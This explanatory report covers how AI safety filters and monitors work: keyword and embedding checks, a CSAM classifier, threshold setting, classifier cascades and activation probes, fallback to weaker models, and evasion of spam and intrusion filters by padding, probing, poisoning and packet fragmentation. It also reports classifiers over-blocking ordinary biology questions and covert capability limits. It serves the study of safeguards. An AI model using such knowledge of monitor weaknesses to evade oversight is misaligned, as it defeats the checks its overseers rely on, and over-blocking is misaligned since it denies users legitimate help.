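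Users can be left unsure why an image was blocked. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes getting a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. The code contained the embeddings of the 17 concepts but not their names, so users could not tell from it which concept the dolphins had resembled. Researchers later recovered the concepts from the embeddings and found sexual terms, so the checker had nothing to compare a gory picture with. Most fields in the official documentation, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, contain only "More information needed".

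A checker like this acts after the generator has produced an image. *Latent Guard* applies a similar comparison to the prompt, before the service uses any computing power to generate a picture. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues wanted the system to match meanings instead of spellings, while keeping the main advantage of a keyword list: an operator can add an entry without retraining anything. With "violence" on the list, the system should stop "two men fighting".

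Comparing a prompt's ordinary embedding with a concept's doesn't work well, because the other words in the prompt pull its embedding away from the concept. In "a man gets murdered", only the last word relates to murder. Liu and colleagues therefore left the generator's text encoder unchanged and trained one extra layer on top of it. The layer processes the prompt and one listed concept together, and gives more weight to the words that relate to the concept.

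Much of the training signal here also comes from near-misses. A language model wrote prompts containing each forbidden concept, then removed the concept and kept the rest, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the embedding of the first prompt towards "murder" and pushes that of the second away. Since the man appears in both, the layer has to learn to distinguish them by the verb.

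The system blocks a prompt if its distance from any listed concept falls below a single threshold. The system can store the concepts' embeddings, but the extra layer must process the prompt again for each concept, so a longer list takes more computation. The Aho–Corasick search for keywords avoids this extra work. Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 723 harmful concepts and kept 145 of them out of training to test whether the layer could handle entries that an operator adds later. They report that the method recognises concepts even when they are worded differently and resists some adversarial prompts.

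### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so developers can't simply collect examples of it, and outsiders can't rerun a company's tests. To find known images, services use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of material investigators have already verified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so finding them takes a classifier. OpenAI checked uploads with one from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. It had little choice, since fewer than five such classifiers were on the market, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

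On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new classifier. A model card is a document that explains how developers built a model, how well it performs and where it falls short. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on data from past cases at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that access to the data was restricted. The classifier also gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated.

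OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also said that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports them as two results. Neither figure shows how many abusive images both tools miss.

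Three companies that tried the classifier early each reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The other 28% were not necessarily harmless, since they could include CSAM that investigators already knew about. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's ban rules as well as the classifier's accuracy. Only SafetyKit reported a detection rate, which was 90% and covered only cases involving drawings or animations.

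The most troubling result in the card is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It was therefore roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss a picture of an abused Black child. The tags are estimates, and US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look, but those problems seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Narrowing it without flagging more innocent photographs requires better data or a better model.

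Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures and expect it to investigate the cause. Other developers don't release comparable numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. The card's stated limitations include the lack of common standards in the field and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data.

OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations it approves. ROOST, a non-profit whose review software works with the classifier, says in its announcement *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The review requirement makes sense given the partners' results, because automatically reporting every flag would accuse some innocent people of a serious crime.

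### Setting the threshold and the safety margin

If a score were a true probability of harm, choosing a threshold would be a matter of weighing costs. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful exchange and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of letting the exchange through is higher, which means when

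$$pM > (1-p)B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

An operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though most content just above that threshold is harmless.

Scores are rarely probabilities of this kind, because developers usually train classifiers on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than a service sees. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, and the scores are accurate for that mixture. In the hypothetical service where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 multiplied by odds of 1 to 99,999, or about one chance in 1,000. The cautious operator who wants to block everything above 0.1% would therefore set the threshold at about 0.99, even though such a high threshold looks lenient. Because the base rate is usually unknown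 and how much each kind of error matters is a judgment, developers tend to choose thresholds by counting errors on real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin for hacking requests. The classifiers aim to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers ask for. The safety margin extends the blocking beyond these two kinds of request. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the wrongful blocks to frustrate users.

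Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary, so the margin moves that boundary into harmless territory, where a slightly low score lets through something innocuous. The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because someone who pushes a request slightly past the filter may only reach material inside the margin, which is probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which releases some specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal one.

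The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it gives the operator considerable discretion. Anthropic decides where the margin ends and real danger begins, so it also decides whether a reported bypass counts as minor. At the end of June 2026 it classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. An outsider can test such a claim only by examining what the model produced and asking whether weaker tools could have produced it too.

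Operators can create a safety margin through the written rules as well as through the threshold. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including ones about ordinary health. Anthropic replaced that classifier in August 2026. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a less capable model.

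Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce wrongful blocks without letting more dangerous requests through. It is hard to judge from outside whether it did so here, because Anthropic gives no detection rate to compare with the 85%. The company says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, including legitimate questions from toxicologists.

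## How the layers are combined in a running service

The original Constitutional Classifiers added almost a quarter to the computation needed to run Claude. One classifier checked the request and the other checked the reply, so neither evaluated the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues first addressed this separation, then reduced the added computation. Their system now protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI and Google have built their own systems from similar components.

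### Judging the request and the reply together

A request and a reply can each look harmless alone but be harmful together, for instance when the request gives an ordinary word a special meaning that the reply then relies on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request before the model starts writing, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as they appear, each time in the context of all the earlier text. Because the classifier is itself a language model, the service can store its intermediate results for the text so far and compute only the new tokens, which avoids the delay of rereading a long conversation for every batch.

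The team used an input classifier it had fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku as the exchange classifier, running it on whole exchanges without further training. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as in the older design. But filtering took about 50% more computation, because the system now used a model the size of Haiku, rather than a smaller one, to check replies.

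### How a cascade saves computation

Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a small model is usually enough to establish that. In a cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and a larger one checks only those the first one flags. Because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal, the operator can set the small classifier's threshold very low. Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. This sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, far too much to refuse outright.

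The saving depends on two numbers. If the cheap classifier costs a fraction *r* of what the larger one costs, and passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the cascade costs *r* + *e* times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. Here *r* was about one third:

$$r + e \approx 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$$

The first classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77% of the compute. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore save little, because the total would still be about a third even with no escalation. Any large further saving had to come from a first check that uses less compute.

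Compared with the single exchange classifier, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Part of that reduction came from updating the larger classifier, which needed a third of the computation of its predecessor. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself, less than the 2.3 that the formula gives. Rounding in the published figures may explain some of the gap.

The larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the smaller one flags, so it cannot catch anything the smaller one misses. If the smaller classifier flags only 90% of harmful exchanges, the whole system catches at most 90%. The smaller classifier therefore has to flag nearly everything harmful, even if most of what it flags is harmless.

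### Linear probes

The cheapest check reuses work that the chatbot has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Later layers use them, and normally nothing else does. A linear probe turns them into a score with the same arithmetic as a classifier built on an embedding. If ψ is the list of activations from all the layers at token *t*, *W* the weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is

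$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here σ converts the sum inside the brackets, called the logit, to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of −4 gives a score of 0.02, 0 gives 0.5, and 4 gives 0.98. The activations at any point in a reply depend on both the request and the reply so far, so a probe automatically works as an exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computation required with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They count 46 layers of 4,096 activations in the 27-billion-parameter version, or about 188,000 numbers per token. One multiplication and one addition for each number makes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

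In 2025, Anthropic had already found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also from 2025, reported that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models acting as monitors, using about a million times less computation.

Counts of operations leave out the time spent moving data and waiting for scores. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the probe's effect on a server running Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection AI, on four graphics processors (GPUs). The server held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose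 from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%. But five GPUs then produced slightly less than four had without a probe, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. Having the probe share the four GPUs was more efficient, unless the fifth GPU could also do other work.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

A probe produces a new score after every token, and these scores fluctuate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens and convert the average into a score. The logits in this table are invented.

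| The last 16 logits | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All −4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Fifteen at −4 and one at 8 | −3.25 | 0.04 |
| Eight at −4 and eight at 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All 4 | 4 | 0.98 |

The single logit of 8 barely changes the averaged score, but on its own it would have produced a score of 0.9997 and cut off a harmless reply. Averaging causes a short delay, because a harmful passage has to continue for several tokens before the score becomes high. Averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens worked less well. In the running service, the team uses a moving average in which older tokens gradually lose influence, because it requires storing only one number instead of 16.

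The labels cause another problem. Each one describes a whole exchange, but an exchange can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. Suppose two training exchanges share the same opening and only one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5, although there is nothing wrong with it. The team's solution was to give each position in the exchange a different weight in the training loss:

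$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here *y* is the label, ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and *z̄* is the averaged logit. τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995.

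In a harmful exchange, nearly all the training signal then goes to the third position, so the scores for the harmless opening can stay low. In a harmless exchange, the high score at the third position is a false alarm, and that position receives nearly all the penalty. On recorded attacks, this method beat the original output classifier's training method, which gradually shifted the training signal to the highest score so far.

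Cunningham and colleagues also tested how many layers the probe needs and found that every reduction from the full set let more attacks through. Extra training examples made less difference, as a quarter of the available data was enough. A larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the scores used as labels, so the probe learned to imitate a filter that would take too much compute to run on everything.

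### The complete system at Anthropic

In the final design, a probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined logit above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined logit is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the combined logit is 0.85 and the system blocks the reply, because the probe's score is now too high for the classifier's score to offset.

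Keeping the probe's output in the final decision helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe would be hard to use alone because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. When comparing pairs of classifiers, the team chose the weights that performed best on the test data itself, which slightly overstates how well the combinations work. The effect is probably small for this pair, since equal weights performed almost as well.

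In the hypothetical service, the probe would escalate 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 exchanges, and the system would block about 5,000 of them. The second check would therefore clear about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues express the cost of each design relative to the older pair of classifiers:

| Design | Relative computation |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
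| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe on everything, separate classifier on 5.5% | 3.5 |

The separate classifier probably accounts for most of the remaining 3.5. Running the updated version on all traffic would use about 50 on this scale, a third of 150, so running it on 5.5% of traffic would use about 2.75. The scale compares filters only with each other, not with the model they guard. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

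Each extra component can also break. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound, and recommend testing the system end to end.

### OpenAI checks the topic first

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The first tier only determines whether a conversation is about one of these subjects. It runs several topic classifiers in parallel, some of which use the model's activations, and escalates the conversation if any of them flags it. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It assigns the reply to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk.

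Anthropic's probe, by contrast, already looks for signs of harm. Recognising that a message is about virology is easier than judging whether it is dangerous, so a topic classifier should miss fewer dangerous messages. But a topic classifier has to escalate nearly everything a virologist writes, and the reasoning model in the second tier needs far more computation than a probe. The approach is therefore most practical when sensitive subjects make up a small share of traffic.

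For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that check the reply as the model writes it. The company introduced them with GPT-5.6, the previous generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The service then blocks the rest or resumes. A false alarm at this stage only delays the reply, so OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms than a system that cuts replies off at once.

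Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. The same is true of any probe, whereas an operator can move a keyword list or a guard model to a new chatbot unchanged. A company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't build a probe, because it doesn't have access to the activations.

### Google's two thresholds and very long prompts

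Probes for Google's Gemini screen requests for help with hacking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and covered only what users send, not the replies. Their cascade has a lower and an upper threshold, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score *s*:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

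Anthropic's system sends everything that scores above its threshold for a second check. Google's version flags a prompt on a very high probe score alone and uses the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at around a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most of the versions they compared, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

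"Error rate" here is a weighted average. The rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights apply to rates, not individual cases, so they don't reverse Anthropic's safety margin even though they appear to. In the hypothetical service, where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, each missed attack would count about 10,000 times as much as each wrongly flagged ordinary exchange.

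Long prompts were the hardest problem. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the harmless long prompts in the tests averaged over 900,000. If a probe averages its scores over a prompt that long, a harmful passage of 100 tokens contributes only about one part in 9,000 to the average. The simplest averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over windows of ten tokens and used the highest window average as the prompt's score. Their chosen probe missed 3% of the long attacks. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer text has more windows that could score high by chance. The chosen probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the simple average. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average, a method from Anthropic's 2025 work, flagged 13.6%. Training on long prompts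 also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Alfano and colleagues compare the probes of several developers, including their own:

| Developer | Computation at each token | How the tokens are combined | What carries a label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | One turn |
| Google | Small neural network | Weighted average in short windows, then the maximum | The whole text |
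| OpenAI | Small neural network | Weighted average with decay | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Running summary, updated at every token | One request, action or explanation |

The last column affects what an operator can do with a flag. Alfano and colleagues trained matching probes on the same conversations, some with one label per conversation and others with a label for each piece. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes with detailed labels scored about 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, and the single-label probes scored about 0.64. The single-label probes were slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any harm. Knowing that a conversation contains harm is enough for a later review of an account, but an operator who wants to stop a harmful step and let the model's refusal through has to know where the harm is.

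### What follows a flag

A refusal, a cut-off reply or a pause is more disruptive when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of these stops come from a separate monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the agent, such as destructive changes the user didn't request. This monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

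Flags can also count against an account, and a pattern of them is much better evidence of misuse than a single one. At OpenAI, accounts that reach certain risk levels go to a more thorough automated review and sometimes to a person. The company looks for signs such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove access to the most advanced biology or hacking capabilities, or suspend the user.

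Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app, and their requests arrive under that company's account. The app's developer can attach a user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

What the filters allow can depend on the user's account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of hacking requests when it receives a signal that the user is high-risk. The company loosens the restrictions for vetted security professionals. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard settings and 92% under the settings for vetted professionals. Even the looser settings blocked nearly all of a different set of advanced hacking requests, of which Astra completed 3.5%.

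According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*, the company has similar verification programmes for security work and the life sciences, and it considers "account trust signals" when deciding whether to block. Different accounts can therefore get different results for the same request, and a filter's published error rates may apply to only one group of users.

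### Fallback to a weaker model

The Claude apps choose which weaker model answers a flagged request based on the request's subject and the model the user had selected, according to Anthropic's help pages.

| User's choice | Offensive hacking | Biology with possible harmful uses | Development of advanced AI models | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
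| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No such check | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. Its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. The checks on AI development cover a narrow set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain specialised chips. None of these models has a fallback for attempts to extract its reasoning. Anthropic categorises these blocks as "distillation", the use of one model's output to train another.

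Fallback to a weaker model makes a low threshold easier to justify. For the operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off without fallback is a 0.1% chance of harm. If a weaker answer is only a tenth as bad for an innocent user as no answer, the cut-off drops to about 0.01%. This assumes that fallback prevents as much harm as a refusal would, which holds only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help or has safeguards that stop it. The Opus models have their own classifiers for this reason. If those also block the request, the user has to reword it.

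A saved memory, a file, a web search result or data from a connected service can trigger a fallback too. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 to summarise a folder of scientific papers might get the summary from Opus 5 because one of them is about toxins.

After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. The material that caused the flag is still in the conversation, so it can cause another one. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again, which is easy if the user's own words caused the flag but less useful if a search result did.

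Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation so they can decide what to do next. For developers who use Anthropic's API, automatic switching is off by default. Unless they set up a fallback, a flagged request returns a response marked as successful, with a field indicating that the model stopped because of a refusal. A program that checks only for errors would treat the empty or unfinished answer as complete.

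If a classifier stops a reply partway, the customer pays for the text up to that point at the stronger model's rate and for the replacement at the weaker model's rate. Because the weaker model has to process the conversation from the beginning, Anthropic credits the customer for part of the extra cost.

In June 2026, Anthropic retreated from covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Hidden limits give attackers less to learn from, but they also give honest users worse answers and no way of knowing why.

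## What spam filtering and intrusion detection went through

Email providers and network administrators were filtering hostile traffic long before generative AI needed content filters. Both started with hand-written rules and later tried programs that learn from examples. Spammers and intruders adapted to each method.

### From spam rules to word probabilities

Early spam filters relied mostly on keywords. Their makers assumed that words like "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" occurred only in spam, according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). But some legitimate mail contained them too, and spammers soon evaded the filters with spellings like "V1agra" and "FREEE".

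The programmer Paul Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that a single rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of legitimate mail. After about six months of writing such rules, he found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch and that stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

Graham then switched to a Bayesian filter, which estimates how likely a message is to be spam from the words in it. The filter starts by counting words in two piles of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. Graham's piles held about 4,000 messages each. If a word occurs *b* times in *S* spam messages and *g* times in *L* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

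$$p = \frac{b/S}{b/S + 2g/L}$$

The factor of 2 counts legitimate uses double, which protects innocent mail. A word that occurs 400 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.005), or about 0.95. Words found only in spam get 0.99, and those found only in legitimate mail get 0.01. A word the filter has never seen gets 0.4.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

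$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. "Perl" and "python", both programming languages, had 0.01. The table shows the formula's results for messages that contain only these words.

| Words in the message | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| sex | 97% |
| sex, sexy | 99.97% |
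| sex, sexy, python | 97% |
| sex, sexy, python, perl | 25% |

Graham's filter blocked any message with a spam probability above 90%, so it would let the last message through. Counting innocent words as evidence keeps the filter from blocking a friend's email over one suspicious word. It can also help spammers get past the filter if they can guess which words count as innocent.

Tested only on Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. It also handled deliberate misspellings well. A word disguised this way rarely appears in legitimate mail, so once the filter has seen a few examples, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

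After readers told Graham that other people had already had the idea, he credited two papers from a 1998 conference in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003). One of them, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), includes a small trial under realistic conditions. The researchers trained a filter on a year of one person's mail and ran it on the 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and flagged three legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry.

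### Padding, probing and poisoned training data

Graham expected good filters to stop spammers by making spam unprofitable. Spammers kept sending it, and some began to pad their messages with innocent words.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well padding worked. They trained two filters, one Bayesian and one using maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail email service had labelled as spam or legitimate. Maximum entropy sets the weights of all the words together so that they separate the two groups as well as possible. They then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They tried words chosen without access to the filter, and words found by sending it test messages and seeing which ones it blocked.

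| Source of the added words | Bayesian filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made spam easier to catch | Made spam easier to catch |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 words | 845 to 2,110 words |
| Words frequent in ordinary text but rare in spam (best list) | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick probing of the filter | 59 words, after 3,083 test messages | 20 words, after 4,262 |
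| Thorough probing of the filter | 29 words, after 61,982 test messages | 9 words, after 68,987 |

Random words backfired because so many spammers were already using them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites this research as evidence that adding random or common words without feedback doesn't work. The first two rows support that claim, but the third shows that a better-chosen list could work without any test messages.

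The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the Bayesian one on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat by probing. It gave some words very large weights, and a few of those words could outweigh everything else in a message. A test on ordinary mail alone would therefore have favoured the filter that did worse against an adaptive attacker.

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. Attacks based on probing got 63% to 87% of previously blocked spam past the Bayesian filter and nearly all of it past the other. After retraining on examples of the padded messages, both filters caught about as much spam as before the attacks. But the new test messages were padded with words from the same lists, so the result shows only that a filter can recover from an attack it has seen. Spammers could then look for new words, and Lowd and Meek "assume (and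 hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find them.

Retraining gives attackers another opportunity, because they supply some of the new training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular free filter, with messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The user would correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter would learn to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam. When the messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, an error rate at which most users would turn it off and let all the spam through.

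The attack was more conspicuous than the 1% figure suggests. When poisoned messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. One defence measured how much each new message worsened the filter and left the harmful ones out of training. It caught every message of this type without excluding any ordinary spam.

The same defence failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases. The damage appears only when the target message arrives, so testing the filter on older mail doesn't reveal it.

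By 2008 the optimism about learning filters had faded. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, writes that most people in the field had believed Bayesian filters could stop spam for them, but that machine learning had become "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors".

### Evidence from outside the message text

Spammers can reword a message in seconds, but other features of their mail take more work to change. To measure how much such features help, Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on words alone, then added about 35 phrases typical of junk mail, such as "FREE!", and then about 20 other features. These included whether the sender's address belonged to a university, whether the message came through a mailing list, whether it had an attachment, and what time it arrived (most junk mail came at night).

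| What the filter used | Junk caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Words and phrases | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Words, phrases and other features | 98.3% | 100% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the last group, which the researchers had mostly thought up in one short meeting. A few of those features still depended on the text, such as the proportion of symbols in the subject line. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 175 junk and 76 legitimate messages, so the additional features caught seven more junk messages and prevented four wrongful blocks.

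Graham's filter counted words in a message's headers as well as the text people read. The headers record which servers handled the message, and the filter learned the server names that spammers used. Graham thought spammers would find it even harder to produce innocent-looking headers than innocent-looking text.

A sender can forge some header lines, including the address shown as the sender's. Two authentication systems, SPF and DomainKeys, helped with this problem. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DomainKeys, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. Neither shows that a message is welcome, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly. But once a provider knows which domain a message came from, it can keep a record of that domain's behaviour.

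*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes a provider that calculated a reputation for each authenticated domain and used it to classify incoming mail. By 2009, most large providers used reputation to identify junk mail, according to MAAWG (2009), an industry group that works against email abuse.

It is hard to determine how much of the later progress came from reputation, because providers used it alongside text filters that were also improving. But a reputation is harder for a spammer to replace than a word. When a provider blocks a domain, the spammer needs a new one, which starts without a good record.

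### A monitor that reads traffic differently from its target

Intrusion detection systems look for break-ins in two main ways. Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, much as a keyword layer compares text with a list. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a computer or user and flags anything unusual. Signature detection misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection can catch them, but Axelsson points out that an intruder who changes behaviour gradually may teach the system that the intrusion is normal. Spam researchers also encountered this kind of training data poisoning.

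Many commercial intrusion detection systems in the 1990s searched network traffic for attack signatures. The monitor received copies of packets, the small pieces in which computers send data. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that this design had a basic flaw because the monitor has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, often without enough information.

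Suppose a monitor is looking for the string "attack", and the sender adds a packet containing an "X" that the target computer will discard. If the monitor accepts that packet, it reads "attXack" and finds no match, while the target reads "attack". An intruder can also exploit the opposite mistake, in which the monitor discards a packet that the target accepts and so misses part of the attack.

Some of these mismatches were bugs, such as a monitor's failure to check whether a packet was damaged. Others had no simple fix. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux sometimes replaced it with the newer data. To reconstruct what had happened, a monitor needed a record of which operating system each machine was running.

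Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems on the market with a well-known attack on web servers. All four recognised the attack in its plain form but missed it when the packet arrived in fragments, even when the fragments were complete and in the right order. The target computer reassembled them without difficulty.

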